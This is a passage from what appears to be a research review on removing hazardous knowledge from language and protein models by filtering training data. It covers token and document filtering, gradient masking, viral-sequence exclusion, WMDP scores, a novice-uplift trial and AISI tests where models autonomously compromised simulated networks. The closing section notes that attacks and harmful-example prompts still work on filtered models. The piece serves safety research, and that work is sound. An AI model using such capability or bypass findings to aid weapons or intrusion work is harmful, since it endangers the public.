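Rathi and Radford compared the results by asking how much compute a model trained on unfiltered text would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered model. To match the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal, it would need less than 1/7,000 of the compute that the filtered model had used, which they call a 7,000-fold compute slowdown. The slowdown from document filtering was about 30-fold.

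These numbers sound more dramatic than the change in the model's predictions, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −b, a slowdown by a factor of s raises the loss by

$$\frac{L_{\text{filtered}}}{L_{\text{unfiltered}}} = s^{\,b}$$

If b is 0.05, an invented but plausible value, a 7,000-fold slowdown raises the loss by 56% and a 30-fold slowdown raises it by 19%. Comparing methods by loss also unfairly favors those that skip the medical words during training, because the loss is measured on those same words.

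Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance, so the captured fractions were close to 1. A language model graded free-form answers to common health questions, and it rated the answers from models with token filtering about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One token-filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering harmed the answers less.

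Incidental text may be part of the reason. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French although its developers had tried to train it only on English documents, some of which contained a French phrase or two. A forget set of whole documents would have to include a lot of English text to cover such phrases.

They acknowledge that their classifier detects medical words, while the real target is any text that improves medical ability. Some influential text may not look medical, like the passages about Ethiopian names that influenced a guess about where someone had died. But if the models had learned much medicine from such text, they should have scored clearly above chance on the exams. At this scale, most medical ability seems to come from text that looks medical.

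### Larger models and larger gaps

Both document and token filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It measured filtering by a compute ratio, the fraction of training an unfiltered model needs to predict the subject as well as the fully trained filtered model does. A ratio of 1 means that filtering had no effect, and 0 means complete removal.

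The ratio can be high even when the filter misses nothing. In a smaller experiment with children's stories sorted by theme, a model trained without any stories about deadlines still had a ratio of 0.65 on them. Predicting such a story depends mostly on ordinary English, which the model can learn from other stories.

Roland and colleagues think this also explains the effect of scale. A small model spends most of its training learning general language, which carries over to the removed subject, so filtering makes little difference. A larger model trained on more text has already learned general language and gains more from the details of virology, which the filtered model can't learn from the remaining text. The filtered model's ratio therefore falls with size on the removed subjects but stays about the same on the others.

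This seems to contradict the controlled experiments with invented biographies, where larger models could learn a fact from fewer documents and so needed a more complete forget set. As models grow, filtering probably prevents more knowledge, because the unfiltered model would have learned more, but the filtered model probably also learns more from any documents the filter missed. The first effect has been larger in models of up to 5 billion parameters, with a whole subject removed and fairly accurate labels.

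Rathi and Radford warn that filtering's effect may follow a U-shaped curve, with sufficiently capable models learning the subject from the few samples the filter misses. Their largest models, and those of Roland and colleagues, are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Roland and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters.

### When the filter misses some documents

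Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured the effect of leaving part of the forget set unlabelled. They trained models of up to 64 million parameters on simple stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. Because they knew the language of every story, they could choose exactly how much Spanish the filter would miss.

When filtering left even a small share of the Spanish stories in the corpus, the model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly. The corpus contained roughly 720 million tokens of Spanish, so a filter that misses 1% leaves about 7 million, enough to teach the model a good deal of a simple language. Spanish has diffuse dependence in this corpus, since any small part of the text teaches much of what the rest does. A few leftover copies of an invented biography, by contrast, may be too few for a model to learn it. However, the two cases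 are also measured differently, and loss picks up small gains that wouldn't produce a correct answer.

Roland and colleagues saw similar damage on their four technical subjects. When they labelled only half the training data and treated the rest as harmless, the average compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85, so the filtered models had learned almost as much about them as they would have without a filter.

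Both teams tried to solve the problem by changing where the model stores the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues call their method selective gradient masking. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward units. Stories labelled as Spanish updated only this reserved part. For some of the English stories, they switched it off so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. The remaining stories, including any unlabelled Spanish ones, updated the whole model. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

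If the reserved part already handles Spanish, an unlabelled Spanish story changes mostly that part of the model. Gradient measurements supported this explanation. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. With the reserved part removed, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Shilov and colleagues divide 965,000 by 144 million to get what they call the leakage, about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from any text the filter misses.

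Leakage was lower in larger models, and in the largest it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when the labels missed up to 40% of the Spanish text. Roland and colleagues used separate modules for each subject instead of reserved heads and units. With half of the labels missing, they got a compute ratio of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. A forget set for such methods only has to represent the subject well, while one for filtering has to be nearly complete.

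A developer who has only a filter can make it more aggressive. Rathi and Radford found that flipping even a few of their classifier's labels at random made filtering much less effective. But they could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, which removed nearly all of the medical text and a good deal of harmless text. A large model can still learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text if it is trained with enough compute.

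It is also hard to know in advance how many documents a filter will miss. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on test documents written by language models, and the best was a compute-intensive model that followed written instructions. But when they used it to double-check the documents flagged by a fine-tuned classifier that needed less compute, the combined filter slightly increased the trained model's score on hazardous questions. The fine-tuned classifier alone produced the drop to 30.8%. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.

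### What neighbouring subjects lose

Filtering seems to do little harm outside the removed subject. The compute ratio on general text averaged 0.99 across Roland and colleagues' five filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, about 9% of the score above chance, and their weak filter lowered it by 0.1. Differences of this size may be noise, since the weak filter also appeared to raise the score on a reading test by seven points, and there is no clear reason why removing virology would do that.

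Filtering is more likely to harm subjects close to the hazardous one. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, the damage was mainly to ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, they found no significant drop in those subjects or in general knowledge, code or prose, and the results for mathematics were too noisy to interpret. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other sciences. Among filters that damaged medicine equally, their token filters damaged biology less than their document filters did.

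Shilov and colleagues show the trade-off most clearly. They tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on the English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. One filter removed only the articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled as biology. A stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, which are likely to contain much of the remaining biology. The stricter filter removed more knowledge of biology, but it also made the model worse at those other subjects, mostly because it deleted the articles about them.

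Even the narrow filter made the model slightly worse at neighbouring subjects, presumably because biology articles help a model learn medicine. Selective gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter and harmed neighbouring subjects less than the stricter filter did, but it slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5%.

All these experiments target subjects that can be recognised by their vocabulary or labelled by the source of the text, as with Lisp files. Roland and colleagues caution that when a harmful ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly with any method. The tests also measure factual knowledge more than skills. O'Brien and colleagues describe WMDP's biology questions as a measure of factual knowledge, and note that real misuse may require other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools. Some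 of those abilities may depend on text that no biology filter would remove.

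## Removing viral sequences from protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred long. Biologists write it as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. A protein language model learns from these strings much as a text model learns from sentences. Developers usually hide about 15% of the letters in each sequence and train the model to predict them from the rest. To do this well, the model has to pick up regularities in how proteins fold and what they do, so biologists use these models to predict a protein's structure or the effect of a mutation.

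Protein databases usually record which organism a sequence came from. A developer can therefore use labels to find and remove viral sequences, instead of guessing from keywords whether a page is about virology. Related sequences are also easier to find than related pages, because a program can line up two proteins and count the positions where their amino acids match.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used these labels to compare several forget sets in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained ESM-2, a widely used protein model, from scratch at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their corpus, UniRef50, groups proteins that are at least 50% identical and keeps one representative of each group, so it contains far fewer near-copies than web text does.

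### Nested forget sets

The researchers built four filters, which they call exclusion tiers. Each one removes everything that the narrower ones do and more.

| Tier | What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| 2 | Virus families that infect eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi | 130,503 | 0.26% |
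| 1 | All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| 0 | All viruses and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

Tiers 2 and 3 are defined by virus family, so a virus that infects only birds is in tier 3 if another member of its family infects humans. For tier 0, a protein is a close relative of a viral protein if the two match at 30% or more of the aligned positions and the alignment covers at least 80% of the sequence.

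The researchers trained all the models for the same number of steps, on about 315 billion tokens. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and they left out tiers 2 and 3 at 3 billion parameters.

They ran three tests. In the first, each model predicted hidden amino acids in 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins that it hadn't trained on. The second used laboratory experiments that had measured the effects of many mutations in a protein. The model's score for a mutation is

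$$s = \log p(\text{new amino acid}) - \log p(\text{original amino acid})$$

and the result is the rank correlation between these scores and the laboratory measurements, which is zero if the model knows nothing useful. There were 31 viral and 186 non-viral experiments. In the third test, the researchers used the model's attention patterns to predict which amino acids touch in the folded protein although they are far apart in the chain.

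### Larger models lose more

The first two columns of results in the table show the effect of the tier 1 filter on viral proteins. The last column shows how much higher the loss was with tier 0 than with tier 1.

| Parameters | Rise in loss (nats) | Change in mutation-effect correlation | Further rise in loss with tier 0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | under 0.001 |
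| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | 0.012 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | 0.036 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | 0.086 |

The changes in correlation are statistically significant only for the two largest models. Contact prediction on viral proteins also got worse, by 2.8 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter model. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by at most 0.008 nats and the correlation by less than 0.009. Contact prediction on these proteins improved slightly in the largest models.

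The gap on viral proteins grows with model size because the unfiltered models improve faster. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the tier 1 filtered models. The filtered models' improvement was 36% as large as the unfiltered models' on viral proteins (95% interval 13% to 60%) and 99% as large on non-viral proteins (96% to 103%). Filtered text models show a similar pattern.

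Filtering did more than delay learning, at least over the length of these runs. At 650 million parameters, the tier 1 model's loss on viral sequences exceeded the unfiltered model's by 0.038 nats after 25,000 steps and by 0.107 nats after 150,000. If the model had been learning the same things more slowly from the remaining proteins, the gap should eventually have started to close. The original ESM-2 trained for 500,000 steps, so a later reversal is possible, but the curves show no sign of one. But Maiwald and colleagues could restore the lost performance with modest resources when they had access to the removed data.

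### What the remaining proteins teach

The widest filter removed all viral sequences and their close relatives from the training data, but the 3-billion-parameter model kept more than half of its ability on the 18 viral experiments for which Maiwald and colleagues report separate scores. The unfiltered model had a correlation of about 0.26 and the tier 0 model 0.14, which gives a captured fraction of 0.45.

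Some of the predictive ability that remains after filtering probably comes from rules that apply to all proteins. For example, putting a water-loving amino acid into a protein's tightly packed core tends to destabilise the protein, whatever organism it comes from. This would explain why, in the two largest models, filtering damaged predictions of stability less than predictions of fitness, meaning how well the protein or virus functions with the mutation. Whether a mutation helps a virus enter a human cell depends on details that a model can't learn from bacterial proteins.

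In this respect, stability is more like a procedure, with support spread across the whole corpus, and fitness is more like a collection of facts about particular proteins. The comparison is loose, and the evidence is limited. Only six of the viral experiments measured stability, while 21 measured fitness, and the two sets involved different proteins.

### Most of the loss comes from one family

Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the rise in viral loss in the 3-billion-parameter tier 1 model, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. But retroviral sequences made up only about 3% of the removed sequences (12,703 of 434,907) and 0.03% of the corpus.

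Retroviruses are over-represented in the test, with 926 of the 5,161 viral proteins, but that explains only part of their share of the increase in loss. The published figures imply that filtering raised the loss by roughly 0.75 nats on retroviral proteins and 0.05 nats on other viral proteins. The unfiltered model had a loss of 1.05 nats on retroviral proteins, which means it typically gave the right amino acid a probability of about 35%. Filtering cut that to about 17%. For the other viruses, the probability fell by only about a twentieth of its value.

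The drop in the mutation tests was also uneven. The correlation fell by 0.342 on average in the six retroviral experiments, which account for just over half of the total drop across all 31 experiments. It fell by 0.294 for Flaviviridae, the family of the dengue and Zika viruses, but there were only three experiments and the interval includes zero. For Orthomyxoviridae, the influenza family, it fell by 0.018 over nine experiments.

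A small loss on influenza proteins after filtering can mean that the unfiltered model already predicted them poorly, so it doesn't show that the model can work them out from other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering did more damage to families that the unfiltered model predicted well. The unfiltered model predicted Retroviridae best.

Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) show in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* that a model can predict viral proteins poorly even before any viral sequences are removed from its training data. They measured perplexity, which would be 20 for a model that guessed evenly among the 20 amino acids and 1 for a perfect model. The 600-million-parameter model ESMC had a median perplexity of 3.2 on proteins from cellular organisms and 15.3 on viral proteins. In the databases they searched, groups of cellular proteins outnumbered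 viral groups by 119 to 1. Influenza's family was still among those predicted poorly at 6 billion parameters.

Bigot and colleagues suggest that models predict retroviral proteins well because many of these proteins have relatives in ordinary cells. For example, reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, occurs both in retroviruses and in stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genomes of plants and animals. The tier 1 filter leaves those cellular relatives in the corpus. If they were enough, filtering should have hurt predictions for retroviruses least, but it hurt them most. The relatives may help a model learn from retroviral sequences, but they didn't make up for removing those sequences.

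### Narrow filters and close relatives

In the 650-million-parameter model, removing only the families that infect humans raised the loss on viral sequences by 0.102 nats. Removing all viruses and their relatives (Tier 0) raised it by 0.161 nats, which is 1.6 times the effect from removing 42 times as many sequences. Tiers 2 and 3 also had little effect on the virus families they left in the corpus. The model's performance on each family seems to depend mainly on that family's own sequences, much as each fact in the influence studies had its own documents.

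These averages depend on which proteins are in the test. Viruses from the human-infecting families make up 43% of the viral test proteins but only 13% of the viral sequences in the corpus, so the narrow filter appears more effective than it would on a representative sample. In the contact test, which used a different set of proteins, tier 3 lowered precision by only 0.41 points and tier 0 by 3.60. That difference may arise partly because fewer of the proteins in the contact test came from human-infecting families, but knowledge of how proteins fold may also come from a wider range of training data than knowledge of their exact sequences.

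Removing close relatives matters more as models grow. The extra loss from tier 0 was 16% as large as the tier 1 effect at 150 million parameters, 29% as large at 650 million and 49% as large at 3 billion. Larger models seem to benefit more from non-viral sequences related to viral ones. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) describes a study with a compatible result, in which influence functions gave the highest scores to training proteins related to the one under study. A forget set based only on the viral label would therefore miss more of the relevant data for a larger model.

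The filtered model's loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.006 nats of the unfiltered model's, but this average would barely change if removing the relatives made the model worse only on proteins like them. Tier 0 removes 1.9 million non-viral sequences, about 4% of the non-viral corpus. If similar proteins also make up 4% of the test, a 0.1-nat increase in loss on each would raise the average by only 0.004 nats. Someone who studies those proteins might find the filtered model noticeably worse.

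### ESM3-open and Evo 2

Developers have also filtered viral sequences out of the training data for models they released for general use. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe how they did this for ESM3-open, a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters, in the supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*. They listed about 4 million sequences that were labeled viral and whose close matches were almost all viral too. They made a second list of sequences from organisms on the US government's register of dangerous agents and toxins. Then they searched all their training data for matches to either list and removed 10.6 million sequences, roughly 0.4% of the total.

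A viral protein with many cellular relatives wouldn't qualify for Hayes and colleagues' first list, but tier 0 removes both the protein and its relatives. They were trying to spare non-viral proteins, and mostly succeeded. ESM3-open's mutation-effect correlation was 0.17 on viral proteins and 0.45 on others, compared with 0.28 and 0.46 for a model trained on unfiltered data with the same compute.

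The captured fraction on viral proteins is 0.39, but this probably understates how much virus-specific knowledge the filter removed. ESM3-open's correlation of 0.17 is about the same as that of BLOSUM62, a fixed table of how readily one amino acid replaces another across proteins in general. If that is the floor for a model with no information about a particular viral family, the filter removed everything above it. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the model contains "essentially no information" about the evolutionary statistics of the viral families they tested. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because two predictors can have the same average score for different reasons. ESM3-open also predicted the structures of viral proteins nearly as well as the unfiltered model, with an accuracy score of 0.56 against 0.60.

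Evo 2 works with DNA instead of proteins. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2026) trained it to predict the next letter of DNA, using 9 trillion letters. The New York Times (2026) reports that they left out viruses that infect humans and similar viruses of other animals, plants and fungi. This exclusion is close to the boundary of tier 2. According to ScienceBlog, the model did poorly on the excluded viruses and no better than chance on some tasks. When the team tried to make it produce proteins from such viruses, the results were "effectively random".

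Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, treat Evo 2 as a controlled baseline for studying data filtering. But the most important control, a version of Evo 2 trained with the viruses included, is missing, so nobody can calculate a captured fraction for Evo 2. Its low scores on viruses aren't enough to show what the filter did, because unfiltered models score low on them too. Vieira, Lin and Wilke (2026), in *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models*, compared 41 sets of viral mutations with 33 cellular ones and found that ESM-2 did systematically worse on the viral sets, although it had trained on viral sequences. Some of Evo 2's weakness on viruses might therefore have been there without any filter.

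### Differences from text

Each protein sequence has one source and one subject, so removing an HIV protein takes nothing else out of the corpus. This helps explain why these filters did so little harm to other proteins. A language model may also learn some statistics, history and a good deal of English from a web page about a virus, so removing the page could affect those too.

Protein labels are also more reliable than text filters, which have to infer a document's subject and so wrongly keep many documents and wrongly remove many others. The labels do have gaps, because databases built from soil or seawater samples often don't record which organism a protein came from. But a developer can find the viral sequences in these databases by aligning them with known viral ones, as Hayes and colleagues did.

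Nothing comparable exists for finding the relatives of a text. Two pages can state the same fact in almost entirely different words. Pages can also share most of their words but state different facts, as with the anti-documents used to test fact tracing. A close relative of a page on a dangerous laboratory technique might be a page on a harmless technique with most of the same steps. Before choosing whether to remove the harmless page, a developer would have to decide how similar the techniques are, and could not do so from a percentage of matching letters.

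## Which hazardous skills a forget set could capture

Most hazardous tasks draw on several kinds of knowledge. Making a dangerous virus, for example, would take specialist facts about that virus, a lot of textbook biology, practised laboratory technique, and some idea of what to do when an experiment fails. A forget set might capture one of these and miss the rest, so it is easier to judge whether it could capture each part of a skill than whether it could capture "biology" or "hacking" as a whole.

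### Three conditions for capture

A forget set can capture an ability only if the developer can recognise the text that supports it, if harmless abilities need little of that text, and if the model can't rebuild the ability from what remains.

Labels make viral proteins easy to recognise, and specialist terms do much the same for a page about an obscure pathogen. A page that teaches programmers to check code for mistakes has no such marker, although the same skill helps someone looking for a way to break into a system.

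The need to preserve harmless abilities limits how much text a developer can delete. A developer wouldn't remove all text about operating systems to stop a model from attacking them, because the model also needs that text to help programmers.

A model can sometimes gain an ability even when the documents that teach it most directly are missing from its training text. The language models trained without phrases like "a beautiful five days" learned the construction from related phrases, but the protein models couldn't make up for missing retroviral sequences with proteins from other families. Once a model is in use, it can also read documents users supply or test its guesses on a computer, and changing the training text doesn't prevent that.

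These conditions can conflict. To stop a model from rebuilding an ability, the developer has to add related text to the forget set, but adding more of it removes more harmless knowledge from the model.

### The arithmetic of missed documents

A filter's recall is the share of the relevant documents it catches. If the filter misses documents independently of one another, the number left in the corpus is about the total number of relevant documents times one minus the recall.

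| Documents that state the fact | Average number left at 95% recall | Chance that none is left at 95% recall | Average number left at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | close to zero | 10 |
| 10,000 | 500 | close to zero | 100 |

The estimates of Hoyeon Chang and colleagues imply that a 7-billion-parameter model makes no lasting progress on a fact unless it appears at least 3 to 40 times, evenly spaced, in 3 trillion tokens. The average of half a document left from 10 is below that range. But the original 10 may also have been too few, in which case the model never knew the fact and the filter removed no knowledge. The 50 documents left from 1,000 are above the range. The filter would need a recall above 96% to leave fewer than 40 of them, and above 99.7% to leave fewer than 3.

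The result is similar for the largest BLOOM model. On its accuracy curve, cutting 10,000 relevant documents to 500 would lower accuracy from 55% to about 42%, a captured fraction of 0.24. This assumes that accuracy on a fact cut to 500 documents would match accuracy on a fact that always had 500, which nobody has checked.

The keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used caught 98% of the hazardous documents in their labelled test, and their filtered models scored close to chance on the fill-in questions. Few of the tested facts can have been very common, because even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance. The same filter might work less well for facts that every biology student learns.

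A real filter's misses are correlated. A list of English keywords would miss every relevant page in Russian, and a classifier trained on journal articles might miss forum posts. A recall of 95% could then mean that 19 facts out of 20 lose all their documents while the last one keeps them all. The average number of documents left per fact would be the same as with independent misses, but the model would still learn the last fact as well as it would without the filter.

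Recall can also be misleading for a procedure. Suppose 1,000 documents describe a hazardous technique and another 100,000 describe harmless techniques with the same steps. A filter that catches 95% of the hazardous documents removes less than 1% of the documents that teach those steps. Its developer would still see an excellent recall score, because the labelled test contains only documents about the hazard.

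### What the WMDP questions test

Most of the evidence on filtering hazardous text comes from WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). The questions test knowledge that is a precursor to something hazardous, closely related to it or a component of it. Experts removed any questions that seemed too sensitive to publish.

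Biology accounts for 1,273 of the questions, cybersecurity for 1,987 and chemistry for 408. The biology questions primarily test knowledge, including some of the practical knowledge needed to troubleshoot experiments. In 881 of the cybersecurity questions (44%), however, the model has to review code or analyze network traffic. This requires procedural knowledge, because the model must apply a method to material it may never have seen.

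O'Brien and colleagues used only the biology questions, so their strongest results are for the part of WMDP that relies most on facts. The medical exams that Rathi and Radford used also depend heavily on facts. These tests favour filtering. A useful experiment would be to filter out text about computer attacks and compare the drop on WMDP's 271 questions about background knowledge with the drop on the 881 about code and network traffic. If procedures are harder to remove than facts, the drop should be larger on the background questions.

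WMDP seems to be a reasonable proxy for more sensitive facts. Li and colleagues kept 122 biology questions private because they were too sensitive to release, and found that two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. They caution that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of a plan.

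Even a change in a fact-based score may not reflect a change in knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on deliberately false biology, hoping to make the models harder to retrain, but scores on the WMDP questions often rose instead. They suspect the false documents made the models more familiar with biological concepts and so better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

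### Five parts of hazardous skills

All the verdicts in the table are inferences. Some of the underlying studies removed training text but tested only harmless stand-ins for a dangerous skill, while others tested a skill without tracing which documents taught it.

| Part of the skill | What researchers have measured | Could a forget set capture it? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare specialist facts | Fill-in scores after filtering | Mostly yes | Fairly high |
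| Widely repeated textbook facts | Exam scores after removing a whole subject | Only along with the subject | Moderate |
| Laboratory procedure and troubleshooting | Models' test scores and novices' success, without any filtering | Perhaps an unusual protocol, but not general technique | Low |
| Software exploitation | Simulated attacks without filtering, and prediction of security text after filtering | Known weaknesses perhaps, finding new ones probably not | Moderate |
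| Persuasion and deception | Toxic language and social reasoning, as indirect evidence | Probably not | Low to moderate |

### Rare specialist facts

Specialist facts come closest to meeting all three conditions. Their vocabulary makes the documents easy to find, few other abilities depend on them, and a model can't deduce an arbitrary fact from general biology. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to elicit the missing answers from their filtered models by showing them 16 solved questions or adding text optimised to produce correct answers. Neither method recovered much of the knowledge on the fill-in test.

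These results fit their hypothesis that precise scientific and engineering knowledge comes from a small subset of the training documents, but a single deletion of 43 million documents can't show how small that subset is.

The main doubt is about model size. A filter that leaves three copies of a fact might be good enough for the models tested but not for one a hundred times larger. Some specialist facts are also easier to guess than others. If a virus behaves like its better-known relatives, a model that knows about those relatives may answer questions about the virus correctly without having read anything about it.

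### Textbook facts

A forget set can capture widely repeated facts if it covers the whole subject. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored close to chance on medical exams, which test many facts repeated across textbooks and web pages. But the models also could not give sensible answers to ordinary health questions.

Unlearning experiments give an idea of how much ability a model loses in subjects closer to the hazards. Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity together.

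| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| College biology | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Introductory virology | 52.4% | 25.9% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 49.0% |
| Computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% |

Chance is 25% on all of these tests, so the model lost almost all of its above-chance performance on introductory virology and half of it on computer security. Scores on the broader subjects fell much less. Filtering might do less damage, because RMU scrambles whatever resembles the forget set and Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain set. O'Brien and colleagues found little harm to other knowledge after filtering, but they left virology out of their two main measures of harmless knowledge because it overlaps so much with WMDP. Their result therefore doesn't show how much less useful a filtered model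 would be to a virology student.

There is less evidence for chemistry than for biology. Li and colleagues used their chemistry questions only to measure hazardous knowledge and didn't try to unlearn it, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities. The largest category, with 127 of the 408 questions, covers basic knowledge of materials and their properties, which chemists also need for harmless work. When they unlearned biology and cybersecurity, chemistry scores fell by about three points at most in the three models they tried, so these subjects seem to be fairly separate in the models. Chen and colleagues tested a filter at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, so their results give no separate estimate for chemistry. By analogy with biology, a forget set could probably capture rare facts about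 particular compounds. General synthesis and purification skills would be harder to capture, because so many ordinary chemistry documents teach them.

### Laboratory procedure and troubleshooting

The Virology Capabilities Test tests knowledge of laboratory methods and of why experiments fail. Virology experts developed the questions, which cover knowledge that could be misused but exclude explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), experts scored only 21.1% on the questions that don't involve images, and the Beam model is among the best AI performers. Models have evidently learned a good deal about troubleshooting from text. The scores don't show whether that knowledge came from a few specialist protocols or from biology in general, and a forget set would work only if it came from the protocols.

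Answering such questions is also different from helping someone in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants worked without guidance over eight weeks on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

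Only 5.2% of the participants with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The largest difference in the models' favour was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Participants with models also tended to get further, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 procedural steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks after the fact and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

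The trial is weak evidence that models don't help. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also used models from mid-2025. Still, it helps correct claims made without a comparison group. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models are helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been out of reach, but more than half of the novices in the trial managed cell culture with the internet alone.

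Hong and colleagues didn't study training text, but some of their results bear on what a forget set could do. The models seemed to help most with cell culture, a routine technique throughout biology and medicine, so a developer could hardly remove it without making the model much worse as a biology assistant. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. If people learn the hands-on part of the work by watching others do it, filtering text can't do much to prevent that.

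An unusual protocol that appears in a few hundred papers is a better target for a forget set because it resembles a specialist fact. We don't know whether a model could reconstruct it from more common protocols. Conclusions about laboratory skills are tentative, mainly because the filtering studies tested models on facts about laboratory work rather than on the work itself.

### Software exploitation

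In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in a simulated attack on a weakly defended corporate network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

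AISI then built a much harder network, with stronger security and no planted way in. It reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into this network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the models were given only an objective. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, drawing on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

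Real companies may be harder to attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

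The more important limitation for a forget set is that AISI had no version of these models trained without text about attacks. The models may have relied heavily on thousands of published accounts of past break-ins, but their approach suggests that much of their skill was general problem-solving applied to knowledge every systems programmer needs. A model that had never read about attacks could still learn how the systems work and then look for mistakes in them.

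The effect of extra computing at run time supports the same conclusion. In the April tests, Claude Mythos Preview kept improving as AISI let it process more text per attempt, up to the limit of 100 million tokens. Its training did not change, so the gains came from having longer to work on the problem. A filter that made the model slower at finding a weakness might only increase the computing an attack needs.

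Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their four subjects, and their filtered models became worse at predicting text about it. Much of that text contains facts, such as the names of tools and the details of known weaknesses, which should be about as easy to remove as facts in biology. But worse prediction of security text doesn't show that a model is worse at breaking into a network, and their largest models, with 5 billion parameters, were probably too small to test that realistically. Li and colleagues also warn that removing security knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers.

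### Persuasion and deception

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, such as tendencies to use toxic language or comply with harmful requests. Two other teams had filtered toxic and harmful text from training data and found that, after safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on one team's models, the filtered versions weren't consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes, and prompts containing examples of harmful behaviour still worked on them.

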